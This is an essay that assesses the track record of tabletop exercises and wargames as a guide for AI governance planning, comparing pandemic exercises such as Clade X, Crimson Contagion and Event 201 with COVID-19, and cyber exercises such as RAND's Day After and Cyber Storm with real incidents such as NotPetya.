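# What the Track Record of Tabletop Exercises Says About Their Value for AI Governance Planning

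## What a tabletop exercise is and how its record can be judged

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which a group of officials, managers or experts talk through their response to a fictional crisis. They meet for some hours while a facilitator describes the crisis stage by stage. Participants have assigned roles and explain which decisions they would make, whom they would call and which plan they would follow, but they don't carry out any of these actions.

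Military wargaming is an older, related method. In the 1820s, two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres, and the chief of the Prussian General Staff introduced their game to the army, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Civilian emergency planners now routinely run exercises. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) notes that English hospitals must run a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years.

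Governments, research institutes and AI companies have begun to use tabletop exercises to rehearse AI crises. Some of their scenarios concern loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very hard or impossible. They have few real AI crises to check these exercises against. Health, cyber and defence planners have run exercises for decades and can compare them with real events that came afterwards.

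### The parts of an exercise

Planners begin with an objective. The US federal doctrine for emergency exercises, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), calls for objectives that an observer can check. Its example is that a city's staff issue a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of the first notification.

Planners set the objective first, then write a scenario, the fictional sequence of events, to serve it. They take the hazard from a risk assessment and shape the events so that players must use the capabilities under test. Planners may think the hazard is likely, but they choose many of the details to test the players, so a scenario is only partly a forecast.

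Participants usually play their real-life roles, though in some exercises they play a head of government or a foreign rival. A facilitator runs the discussion and evaluators take notes. In larger exercises, a control team speaks for organisations that are not taking part.

During play, the organisers feed in injects, which are pieces of new information such as a news report, a laboratory result or a call from a minister. According to the World Health Organization's *Simulation Exercise Manual* (2017), each inject should prompt a specific response from the players. For functional and full-scale exercises, US planners list each inject in advance with its time, recipient and expected response. They also keep "contingency" injects ready in case players don't take an expected step. The script keeps play on its objectives, but it makes the course of events weaker evidence of what would really happen,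 because the next inject may arrive whatever the players decided. In free play, the players' choices determine the course of events.

Free play needs adjudication, which means deciding what follows from the players' choices. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists four methods: a ruling by experts, agreement among the players, a model or table of past data, and fixed rules. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, divides games more simply, by whether the umpires have discretion. In a rigidly assessed game, the rules and combat tables alone determine the result, so an analyst can trace it back to the decisions behind it. In a freely assessed game, the umpires determine the result, sometimes by starting from the situation the sponsor needs for the next stage and working out what must have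 happened to bring it about. Rubel values freely assessed games for discovering relationships and defects in plans, but holds that they cannot show who would win. Policy exercises are mostly freely assessed, since they have no combat tables to consult.

Immediately after the exercise, players discuss strengths and weaknesses in a debrief called a "hotwash", and the controllers and evaluators compare notes in a separate meeting. The evaluators then write the after-action report, which describes what an exercise or a real event revealed and what should change. Under the US doctrine, the report includes an improvement plan that gives each corrective action a deadline and an action owner, the named person or body responsible for carrying it out. Senior leaders, or people they designate, review the draft and confirm its findings before it becomes final. The report is in that sense negotiated,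 and an embarrassing finding can be left out of the final version.

### Four types of exercise

WHO describes the tabletop exercise as the only type that needs no existing response plan, so it is a natural first step for a new hazard. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their real coordination tasks in real time, such as handling messages and issuing orders from an emergency operations centre, but no people or equipment move in the field. In a full-scale exercise, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, people and resources may go to the scene and act as if a real incident had occurred. Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which practice under pressure revealed errors that discussion had missed, so a tabletop exercise that finds no faults gives only weak reassurance.

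In a wargame, opposing players make decisions that change what happens next. NATO Allied Command Transformation contrasts wargames with exercises in which evaluators check whether participants follow their training and plans. Wargamers want players to decide for themselves, and JAPCC, NATO's air power centre, regards those decisions and the reasoning behind them as a game's most important data.

In practice, the line between tabletop exercises and wargames is unclear. US doctrine classes both games and tabletops as discussion-based exercises. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that a small hobby game and a multinational exercise can both be wargames. Rubel is stricter and does not count an event as a wargame if its only data are what participants said. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around a table", and that description fits many tabletop exercises.

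One reason to judge tabletop exercises on the record of all four types is that the labels are used loosely. Another is that organisers run the types in series. WHO advises starting with basic exercises and building up to complex ones, so staff who face a real emergency may have been through several kinds. The types also provide different evidence, since free-play wargames produce decisions that can be compared with real ones, while functional and full-scale exercises provide more evidence about the value of practice. Neither kind of evidence necessarily applies to tabletop discussions. A benefit that came from using real equipment under time pressure may not appear when people only describe what they would do.

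### Five things an exercise may do

Organisers credit exercises with several different achievements, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

| Function | What to compare | What is too weak to count |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate the event | Specific features of the scenario with those of the later event | A match on the general type of hazard |
| Predict decisions | Players' choices under free play with real officials' choices in a similar situation | Choices that a script or an umpire forced |
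| Find gaps | Weaknesses in the after-action report with those that a real event exposed | A long list of weaknesses common to every organisation |
| Give practice | Responders who took part with similar responders who did not | Participants' satisfaction on the day |
| Persuade leaders | Plans, budgets and rules before and after, with documents that tie the change to the exercise | Leaders' attendance or praise |

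The scenario is written before anyone plays, so if it resembles a later crisis, the credit for anticipating that crisis goes to its writers, who could have circulated the same story as a memo. The exercise itself adds the players' decisions, which have their own distortions. Rubel observes that players act more aggressively than they would with real lives at stake, partly because the game ends and they don't have to plan for what comes after. Experiments can test whether role-players' choices still forecast real ones, and Kesten Green's studies of conflict forecasting did this.

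Gaps are easier to verify because a gap is usually a fact about the present, which people can check without waiting for a disaster or a war. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive unless the agency formally requested it. In another game, players discovered that none of the US armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault.

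Skryabina and colleagues assess exercises run as practice using the Kirkpatrick model, a scale from health education. Its four levels are whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether they then behaved differently, and whether the organisation achieved better results. The researchers found growing evidence of benefits immediately after exercises but little evidence about the effect on real emergencies, the level that matters most to a sponsor.

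Persuasion should be judged separately because an exercise can persuade people of something false. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), produced by a working group of experienced wargamers, defines a game's utility as the observable effect on national security when stakeholders act on what they learned, and notes that utility can be negative.

### Whether exercises should count as predictions

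Many practitioners object to having their work scored as forecasting. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that "wargames are not predictive". On this view, a game can suggest possible outcomes, but nobody should use it alone to estimate which outcomes are probable. People also can't reproduce a game exactly, because its results depend on human decisions.

Rubel's argument for this position starts with knowledge, which he treats as a simplified model of the world that people build to solve problems. He calls knowledge valid when it corresponds to the world well enough to help. Valid knowledge must therefore have some predictive power, because a commander who has it chooses better than one who guesses. But thousands of small accidents outside anyone's control also influence a war, so the right decision can still fail, and a game that captured the right causes can still end differently from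 the war.

Rubel explains the use of so loose a tool with a scale from the gaming analyst John Hanley, who sorted problems by what people do not know about them. At one end, planners understand every element and can solve the problem with engineering. Further along, problems involve chance with known odds, and then the free choices of an opponent. The other end is "structural indeterminacy", where people understand important parts of the problem too poorly to state it in any of the simpler forms. Games suit these problems because more exact methods fail on them, but the results are as imprecise as the problems. Rubel calls such results "indicative", meaning that at best they point to possible situations and to some links between cause and effect.

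This means a game need not end as history did, but it can still be compared with events in other ways. Rubel himself writes that most games look to the future and that the predictive value of their knowledge is "critical". An indicative finding is often conditional, for instance that if one region's hospitals fill up, nobody has the authority to move patients to another. An emergency that meets the condition tests the finding. Organisers also can't fairly claim foresight when a game matches later events and say that games never predict when it doesn't.

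The profession's standard of validity does not settle this question. Downes-Martin and colleagues require that the sponsor's objectives suit gaming and drive the design, that play follow the design, that the reporting be honest and complete, and that the sponsor accept the game as valid. They rightly call these conditions necessary but insufficient, since a game could meet all of them and still mislead everyone about the world. They also worried about games that look valid but deceive the decision-maker. They note that nearly all scientific fraud occurs where researchers think they already know the answer, feel career pressure and work in a field that does not expect exact replication. They found all three risk factors in wargaming, though they add that risk factors do not prove deceit.

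### Why the record is hard to score

Hindsight is the most familiar difficulty. A reader who knows how a pandemic went will notice the parts of an old scenario that came true and overlook the parts that didn't. Vague scenarios make this easier, because one in which hackers disrupt "essential services" will match some incident almost every year.

An exercise can also match a later event by chance. Suppose that 20 exercises each pick one of 10 equally likely types of pathogen at random, and that one of the 10 types causes the next pandemic. Each exercise has a 0.9 probability of missing, so the probability that all 20 miss is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The chance that at least one matches is therefore about 88%, and on average two would match. Even a famous match, such as that of Event 201, which simulated a coronavirus pandemic in October 2019, therefore proves little on its own.

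More matches, or more detailed ones, would be stronger evidence. Luck alone would produce five or more matches among the 20 only about 4% of the time. If each exercise also had to get an independent second feature right, at odds of one in five, the chance of at least one full match would fall to about 33%. A third such feature would cut it to about 8%. But designers do not choose at random. They read similar risk assessments and may favour the same few pathogens, so several matches can reflect a single expert opinion that could have been formed without an exercise.

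People also remember correct predictions and forget wrong ones. The US Navy gamed a war with Japan many times between the world wars, and in 1950 Admiral Nimitz told the Naval War College that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks late in the war. The UK Ministry of Defence repeats the remark as evidence of what gaming achieved. But Nimitz also said that officers had played out the war "in so many different ways", and a large enough set of imagined wars will include most of what happens in the real one. His remark supports the view that gaming prepared officers mentally, but it cannot show that they knew beforehand which version to believe.

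Nobody can count the misses, because no full list of exercises exists. According to the Ministry of Defence, organisers seldom released findings during the Cold War, for political reasons or because of classification. Researchers therefore work with what sponsors chose to publish. Even with complete records, they could not simply tally the results. Rubel imagines two naval games in which several ships of the same class sink. Both results appear to show a weakness in the design, but in one game the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how the command staff handled the reports. He adds that the same senior experts tend to attend game after game and make similar comments, so a finding can recur because the same person repeats it.

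Studies of real emergencies rarely have a comparison group. Skryabina and colleagues point out that mass-casualty incidents are rare and unpredictable, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any particular training, and that studies often rely on responders' own perceptions. Organisations that hold frequent exercises may also be better run to begin with.

A warning can also avert the event it describes, and simple scoring would then count it as a miss. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month British wargame of a German attack on France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 were operating by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France fell before British help could make a difference. France did not fall in 1914, and the UK Ministry of Defence gives the game part of the credit because the results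 reached Parliament and led the army to rework its mobilisation and transport plans.

If that is right, the forecast from Grierson's game proved wrong because people heeded its warning. But anyone whose predicted disaster never came could offer the same defence, so it needs dated evidence of what changed and why. The ministry's own account wrongly credits the game with the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France signed in April 1904, the year before the game began.

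## Pandemic scenarios compared with COVID-19

Three large exercises about a new respiratory virus took place in the United States between May 2018 and October 2019. At the end of December 2019, China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and within three months the disease, COVID-19, was a pandemic. American laws, agencies and stockpiles had hardly changed in between, so the exercises' findings about them can be compared almost directly with the real response.

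### Clade X

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research group, ran a day-long tabletop exercise called *Clade X* in Washington on 15 May 2018. Ten prominent people acted as US leaders at a series of National Security Council meetings, some of them in jobs they had once held. Julie Gerberding, who led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from 2002 to 2009, played its director, and Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, returned to that role.

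In the scenario, a fringe group that wanted to shrink the human population had put genes from Nipah virus into a human parainfluenza virus. According to the slides shown to players (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2018), the virus spread through the air and each patient infected two or three others. About half of patients had a mild illness but were still contagious. About 20% of the others died, so the overall fatality rate was about 10%.

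The players held four meetings, set four weeks, six weeks, eight weeks and five months after the first illness. They watched mock news bulletins, heard staff briefings and then debated questions such as whether to suspend flights from Germany and Venezuela and what to do about hospitals that refused patients. According to HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*, the outbreak followed a script the players had not seen. The president appeared only in this script, and the players learned of the president's decisions at the next meeting.

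By the fifth month of the Clade X exercise, the fictional virus had killed about 3.1 million people, only 3,543 of them in the United States. *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018), from the organisers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gives a final toll of 150 million deaths within a year, including 15 million Americans. Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation* gives the same global toll but over 20 months, and adds the designer's estimate of 900 million deaths if efforts to make a vaccine kept failing.

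Much of the fifth-month briefing resembles 2020. Many schools had closed, the CDC was encouraging remote work, demand for masks was surging and people were blaming minorities for the disease. States were considering cancelling in-person voting. But the players also dealt with problems that had no counterpart in COVID-19, including a hunt for the terrorists, a ban on liquids and powders that paralysed air travel, and a request to send troops to Jordan.

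The centre ended the day with six policy goals, including the ability to make vaccines for new pathogens "within months not years", a stronger public health system and a national plan for using all the country's hospitals in a catastrophe. The play had little influence on these goals. The centre had already put them on a slide that comes before the closing debrief in the deck, and it planned to analyse the players' unscripted discussion in the following weeks.

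### Crimson Contagion

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the US health ministry, ran the Crimson Contagion series from January to August 2019. It held two tabletop exercises and a seminar, then a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. The functional exercise involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council, with officials working from more than 35 operations centres. The players were largely the people who would have to manage a real pandemic, whereas most players in Clade X were former officials.

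The Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 avian influenza and carry it home. Doctors detect the first U.S. case in Chicago. Forecasters in the scenario expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die.

That is a fatality rate of about 0.5%, much closer to COVID-19's than the 10% in Clade X. The death toll was also of the right order of magnitude, since US deaths from COVID-19 passed 600,000 in June 2021 and one million in 2022. But the fictional officials had common antiviral drugs that worked against their virus and a stockpiled vaccine they could use as a first "priming" dose. Real officials had neither in early 2020.

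HHS found that it was responsible for leading a pandemic response but lacked the powers to do so. A 2016 presidential directive allowed HHS to lead but gave it no means of assigning tasks to other departments or paying them, while a 2003 directive gave the lead to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Some officials thought HHS led everything, while others thought it led only on health and left the wider consequences to FEMA, the federal disaster agency. During the exercise, both agencies sent the National Security Council briefings with partly different information, and senior officials did not know which to use.

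This finding held up well. The health secretary led the White House task force at first, the vice-president replaced him in late February 2020, and FEMA took over operational coordination in March. Politics may explain some of these changes, but such changes are also what one would expect if HHS could not direct the rest of the government.

HHS estimated it would need more than $10 billion immediately to secure vaccines and other medical supplies, but its emergency fund held very little. It expected money from Congress could take two months or more to arrive. It also thought a nationwide emergency declaration under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law, was "unlikely".

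HHS correctly identified the gap but misjudged how politicians would react. Congress approved $8.3 billion in early March 2020, less than two weeks after the White House asked for money. President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act on 13 March.

The United States could not make enough masks, needles, syringes or vaccines for a severe pandemic, and HHS expected other countries to keep their stocks for their own citizens. Officials were also unsure whether they could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to get more. Equipment shortages followed in 2020. The Clade X slides also mention shortages, but HHS explained that they would be hard to end because every country would be trying to buy from the same overseas factories.

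**Coordination.** States had no standard form for requesting federal supplies, so they wrote essay-style requests. Federal agencies often failed to acknowledge these requests, so states sent them again. One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators, but HHS had assessed the state's needs differently and refused. The state was unprepared for the refusal. In March 2020, New York's governor and President Trump argued in public about how many ventilators New York needed. HHS and FEMA also used separate information systems, so staff had to copy requests from one to the other by hand.

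The participants tried remote work and found that they had too few laptops and that their networks could not handle enough users at once. Their continuity plans assumed a short disruption, although a pandemic might last a year or more.

HHS acknowledges that the exercise itself caused some of the confusion. Play began 47 days into the fictional US outbreak, by which time real officials would probably have sorted out which conference calls to join. The CDC also did not use all its normal systems for sharing data. These flaws affect the findings about conference calls and information sharing more than the findings about law, money and manufacturing, which HHS could check against documents.

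### Event 201

On 18 October 2019, 15 leaders from business, government and public health met in New York for Event 201, a three-and-a-half-hour tabletop exercise. The Johns Hopkins centre organised it with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The players included a deputy director of the US CDC, managers from Lufthansa and Marriott, and George Gao, the head of China's CDC. They discussed medical supplies, trade and travel, finance, and communication.

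The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* page describes a coronavirus that passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil. People with mild symptoms spread it, air travellers carry it abroad, and eventually no country can control it. After 18 months it has killed 65 million people.

The choice of a coronavirus made Event 201 famous and fed conspiracy theories, but it required little foresight. The designers modelled their virus largely on SARS, a coronavirus that had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. The fictional virus also differed greatly from the one that causes COVID-19. In a fact sheet, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2019) gave it a fatality rate of 7% and assumed that half of all cases would need hospital care. The centre later added a disclaimer to Rivers (2019), *Event 201 Model*, warning that the model did not apply to the new outbreak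 because the epidemiological inputs differed. The influenza in Crimson Contagion was a better guide to COVID-19's severity than the coronavirus in Event 201.

The designers were also too pessimistic about vaccines. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2019) told players that a vaccine would "likely take years", and Clade X's briefers had estimated that one would take more than 12 months. Britain and the United States authorised their first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

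The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020) contains seven recommendations from the three hosts. Several concerned problems that arose over the next two years, such as the supply of vaccines to poorer countries and the spread of misinformation. The hosts also urged governments to keep travel and trade going, warning that a fast-moving, lethal pandemic might lead politicians to stop the movement of people and goods. They listed the closure of shops and other customer-facing businesses among the effects of fear in past outbreaks.

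They were right that politicians would react this way. But they treated closures mainly as a mistake to prevent, so their recommendations gave little help to a government that had decided to close its borders or businesses and needed to know how to do it or when to stop.

### Hits and misses

The table counts a feature of the pandemic as foreseen if at least one exercise included it in the scenario or the findings. "Partly" means the organisers foresaw the problem but were wrong about its scale, timing or outcome.

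| What happened from 2020 | What the exercises contained | Anticipated? |
|---|---|---|
| People with mild illness spread the virus despite travel bans | Part of the scenario in Clade X and Event 201 | Yes |
| Masks, ventilators and other supplies ran short | Clade X; Crimson Contagion also explained why | Yes |
| Leadership of the US response was unclear and changed hands | Crimson Contagion named the conflicting directives | Yes |
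| Federal and state leaders clashed | Clade X, over quarantine; Crimson Contagion, over supplies | Yes |
| Misinformation spread | A discussion topic and recommendation in Event 201 | Yes |
| HHS needed emergency money | Crimson Contagion found the gap but expected a slower rescue | Partly |
| Schools closed and staff worked from home | Clade X and Crimson Contagion, without closures as long as the real ones | Partly |
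| Governments closed borders and businesses | Event 201 warned against this but did not plan for it | Partly |
| Vaccines arrived within a year | All three stressed vaccines; Clade X and Event 201 expected a longer wait | Partly |
| The United States suffered unusually heavy losses | Clade X's death toll implied this, without explaining it | Partly |
| The CDC's first test kits failed | Nothing | No |
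| The White House sidelined the CDC | Nothing | No |

*Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*, a retrospective published in Scientific American in August 2020, focuses mainly on what the exercises missed. Some of its criticisms are fairer than others.

The slides from Clade X don't include a testing failure like the one early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The CDC began sending test kits to public health departments on 6 February 2020, and within three days laboratories were reporting that the kits did not work. Other laboratories had developed their own tests, but none had permission to use them until 29 February. In Clade X, a slide at the first meeting told players that the CDC had developed a test, and no later slide mentions a problem with it.

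Crimson Contagion could hardly have exposed this failure, because play started too late. Its starting point corresponds to 7 March 2020, 47 days after the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case and a week after the first laboratories received permission. HHS did list diagnostic tests among the supplies that might run short, so Scientific American's claim that no exercise anticipated a shortage goes too far. But buying more supplies in advance would not have fixed a faulty kit or persuaded a regulator to allow alternatives. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who took part in Crimson Contagion, told the magazine that exercises often overlooked laboratory testing.

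The exercises also missed the possibility that political leaders would contradict their own health agencies. The CDC stopped giving press briefings in March 2020, while the Trump administration told the public that the virus was less serious than experts believed. Four former CDC directors later wrote that the administration had undermined the agency. The political conflicts in Clade X were between the federal government and state governors, and they ended easily. Between meetings, the governor of Massachusetts agreed to maintain a quarantine and the governor of Arizona "relented".

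The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) noticed that politics was absent, and its recommendations on school closures advised that future exercises should examine "the political aspects involved in managing pandemics". HHS also recorded the CDC's communication with the public as a success, but that success depended on the White House allowing the CDC to speak, a condition nobody had tested.

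Crimson Contagion partly anticipated the school closures of 2020. In the exercise, the CDC advised states to delay the start of the school year by six weeks, after first recommending two. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week, and state officials realised that many children relied on school for hot meals. Several states found that closing schools was much more complicated than they had expected. But in 2020 most American schools closed in March and stayed shut for the rest of the school year, and most states ordered residents to stay at home. The organisers' documents for the three exercises do not discuss restrictions on this scale or how to lift them.

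The criticism about rankings is the weakest, because a wrong ranking is weak evidence about the value of exercises. The Global Health Security Index, a scoring system based on more than 100 factors, rated the United States the best prepared of 195 countries in 2019, and President Trump held up a copy of the report at a briefing in February 2020. Some countries with much lower ranks, such as Vietnam, then responded faster and more coherently.

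The Johns Hopkins centre helped to produce the index, but in its own exercise, Clade X, the United States fared worse than the world as a whole, with about 4% of the population and 10% of the deaths. By August 2020 the country had about 23% of the world's reported deaths from COVID-19. Clade X deserves only modest credit for anticipating this, because its toll came from a model built for an American audience, and none of the three exercises compared how well different countries would respond.

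### Foreseeing weaknesses and foreseeing events

The exercises were better at finding institutional weaknesses than at predicting the course of events. The conflicting directives and the reliance on foreign masks already existed in 2019, and any severe pandemic, whether influenza or a coronavirus, would have exposed them. The organisers were less accurate when they had to guess future developments, such as how deadly the virus would be, when a vaccine would arrive or how fast Congress would act.

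Some of the weaknesses were easy to predict. Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise, and Atlantic Storm in 2005 had already shown overwhelmed hospitals, exhausted vaccine stocks and power struggles between federal and state leaders. Crimson Contagion deserves more credit than Clade X or Event 201 because its findings were specific enough to act on. HHS identified which directives conflicted, which fund was nearly empty and which request form did not exist.

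Even so, Crimson Contagion did not examine a large part of a pandemic response. Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argues that biosecurity experts often neglect the "middle game" between early containment and the arrival of a vaccine. In this period, health workers must test people, trace their contacts and quarantine them. Scientific American makes a similar complaint about the discussions that followed Clade X and Crimson Contagion. The complaint is only half right about Crimson Contagion, since most of HHS's findings concerned coordination, but none concerned contact tracing or the reliability of tests.

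Ryan Morhard of the World Economic Forum, one of the organisers of Event 201, conceded that his group's preparations were "not commensurate to what we need". He meant a network to coordinate supplies and regulations across countries, which the group was still building when the pandemic began.

The failed tests and the sidelined CDC were also institutional weaknesses, so exercises do not automatically find them. The players in Crimson Contagion found problems with tasks they had to perform, such as requesting ventilators or working from home. Nobody in Clade X had to produce a working test or keep the president's trust, because the script already included the test and the president's decisions. The organisers had the relevant knowledge. On 26 January 2020, Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins centre, publicly listed what the United States needed to prepare for the virus, including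 "very high numbers of reliable diagnostic tests".

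## Cyber scenarios compared with cyber incidents

Only one pandemic has tested the exercises of 2018 and 2019, but cyber planners can compare about thirty years of exercises with several serious incidents. Many of the cyber scenarios describe a hostile state that cripples American phones, power and banks within days. Nothing like that has happened, but hackers have stolen government secrets, held companies to ransom and done billions of dollars of damage through a single software update.

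### The Day After in Cyberspace

RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government, devised the Day After format to study strategic crises after the Cold War. *"The Day After ..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used it to examine the spread of nuclear weapons. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) then applied it to attacks on computer networks, at the Pentagon's request. That exercise ran six times between January and June 1995, with more than 170 participants, including four-star officers, senior officials and executives from large computer companies.

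A session lasts about four hours. Players form groups of eight to ten and act as senior advisers preparing the US president for a National Security Council meeting. In the step called "The Day Of", they read about a growing crisis and spend about 50 minutes revising a draft memo to the president. The memo lists options to tick, with blank lines for new ones, and players vote where they can't agree. In "The Day After", they read that the enemy has struck and revise another memo. They then return to the present for "The Day Before" and decide which policies, research or intelligence work could prevent such a crisis or limit the damage.

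As in Clade X, the president's decisions were scripted and did not depend on what the players recommended. RAND mainly wanted the proposals players make in the final step, while the crisis is still fresh in their minds.

The scenario begins in May 2000, with Iran trying to dominate the Persian Gulf and the United States preparing to send troops to defend Saudi Arabia. Phone service fails in northern California and Oregon, a Saudi refinery explodes, and a passenger train in Maryland hits a misrouted freight train, killing more than 60 people. Cash machines then malfunction in Georgia, a computer worm corrupts the database that the Pentagon needs to move its forces, and an Airbus crashes near Chicago. All these failures come within two weeks. The president never learns how many Iran caused, because American opponents of the war may have caused some.

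Molander and colleagues considered three other scenarios, including a Chinese campaign over Taiwan, and chose the Gulf because senior players would find it believable. They acknowledge that they deliberately packed the most severe threats they had found into a short period, so the number of disasters is weak evidence of what RAND expected to happen.

The players widely agreed that one office close to the president should lead on the problem and that the government should assess its vulnerabilities. Many also wanted a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a protected core of networks that would keep the country running. The designers had written this idea into the exercise. One comment summed up the players' attitude to it as "We don't know what it is, but we must have it". One of the seven groups in the last run thought it was neither feasible nor affordable.

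Their most durable finding was that officials might not know whether a failure was an attack or an accident, or whether an attacker was a government or a criminal. The answer would determine whether soldiers or police should respond. RAND used the format again in March 1996, when about 60 people met to suggest security research for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as Anderson and Hearn describe in *An Exploration of Cyberspace Security R&D Investment Strategies for DARPA*.

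### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the Pentagon ran an exercise with real hacking, which *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs from declassified documents. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, who wanted to force the United States to change its policies towards them. Officials from several agencies defended against them.

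The NSA team used ordinary equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet. It showed that it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks, and it broke into Defense Department networks and seriously degraded the military's ability to command its forces. One team member later said that the defenders were "on the run" by the third day and that the team had used only about 30% of what it could have. A further phase added physical attacks, including one in which people playing North Korean special forces hijacked a ship.

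The NSA team's test attack on military computers provides much stronger evidence than the RAND scenario, which assumed that such an attack would work. But the team tested only whether hackers could get in and disrupt the networks. The idea that a foreign government would use such access to coerce Washington came from the exercise's script.

A Marine Corps general who observed the exercise reported that officials had difficulty telling crimes from directed attacks, as RAND's players had predicted. The same difficulty arose eight months later, in February 1998, when intruders broke into unclassified military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, which the United States was preparing to bomb. Investigators eventually traced the break-ins, which they named Solar Sunrise, to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli.

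Martelle says the exercise led the Pentagon to create its first joint cyber command in December 1998, although Solar Sunrise had by then exposed the same weakness. In 1998 investigators also discovered Moonlight Maze, in which hackers they traced to Russia had been copying military and research files for about two years. Neither RAND nor the NSA team had focused on this kind of quiet, prolonged theft.

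### Exercises for governments and whole industries

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) held its first Cyber Storm exercise in February 2006. According to eWeek's *Feds Deem Operation Cyber Storm a Success*, 115 public, private and international agencies responded to a fictional campaign of physical and internet attacks, and nobody hacked any real systems.

In February 2010 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, staged an exercise called Cyber ShockWave, which CNN broadcast. Former officials played the cabinet. In the scenario, malware from a basketball app spread across millions of smartphones and overwhelmed the phone networks, and much of the eastern United States then lost power. The players couldn't work out who was responsible, and they disagreed about whether the president had the legal power to make phone companies cut off infected customers.

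DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the later Cyber Storms as functional exercises. CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2020) describes three days of play in August 2020 with more than 2,000 players and observers from about 210 organisations. In the scenario, two states shared hacking tools with criminals and activists. The tools exploited three services that the whole internet depends on: the directory that turns web names into addresses, the certificates that prove a site is genuine, and the protocol that routes traffic between networks. Each organisation chose an attack from eight storylines and adapted it to its systems, so staff practised on weaknesses their employers already knew about.

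Most of the findings were about coordination. Some organisations responded more slowly because their staff were working from home. CISA also concluded that officials could recognise separate incidents as one campaign only if the victims reported them.

NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, has run an exercise for the electricity industry, GridEx, every two years since 2011. In the scenario for the third GridEx, in November 2015, bombs, attack drones and cyberattacks left millions of people without power, according to *GRIDEx III*, an account for electric cooperatives. More than 4,400 people took part. NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* puts the number of participants in 2023 at more than 15,000. The 2025 scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, as RTO Insider reported in *GridEx VIII Highlighted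 Areas for Improvement* (2026). Afterwards NERC recommended better emergency communication between the bodies that coordinate the grid, and clearer rules on countering drones, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*.

Organisers often took their scenarios from recent events. This is a sensible way to choose practice material, but a scenario's resemblance to those events doesn't show foresight. In January 2019 CISA ordered federal agencies to guard against hackers who were tampering with domain name records, and it then built Cyber Storm 2020 partly around the same weakness. SC Magazine reported that Cyber Storm VIII, held in March 2022, focused on ransomware and data theft. Ransomware had stopped a major American fuel pipeline ten months earlier. The 2024 exercise concerned data in the cloud and mainly affected food and agriculture, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action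 Report* (2024). Chinese hackers had read American officials' cloud email the year before.

### Seven incidents

On 23 December 2015, five weeks after GridEx III, hackers attacked three Ukrainian electricity distributors. Up to 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to congressional testimony by NERC's chief executive (Cauley, 2016). The hackers, whom Western governments later identified as Russian military intelligence, had sent infected emails to staff and stolen their passwords. They then opened circuit breakers from the operators' own screens and flooded a call centre with calls. In RAND's scenario, automated calls similarly paralyse the phones at an army base.

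Ukrainian crews restored power by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. The operators' decision to run the grid without their computers mattered most. A year later the same hackers used malware that operated breakers automatically, and part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. Exercise designers had anticipated that a hostile state would attack a power grid during a conflict, but had imagined much larger and longer blackouts.

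In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive malware called NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that many Ukrainian companies used. The malware spread by itself through the networks of multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

RAND had described an attack through software updates 22 years earlier. In its scenario, attackers hide code in a new release of telephone exchange software, and an Airbus crashes after a recent update to its flight controls from an outside supplier. But the designers had not imagined an attack that spread beyond its target and mostly hurt bystanders. The scenario therefore gave no practice in deciding when to disconnect networks or how to rebuild them, as managers at the affected companies later had to do.

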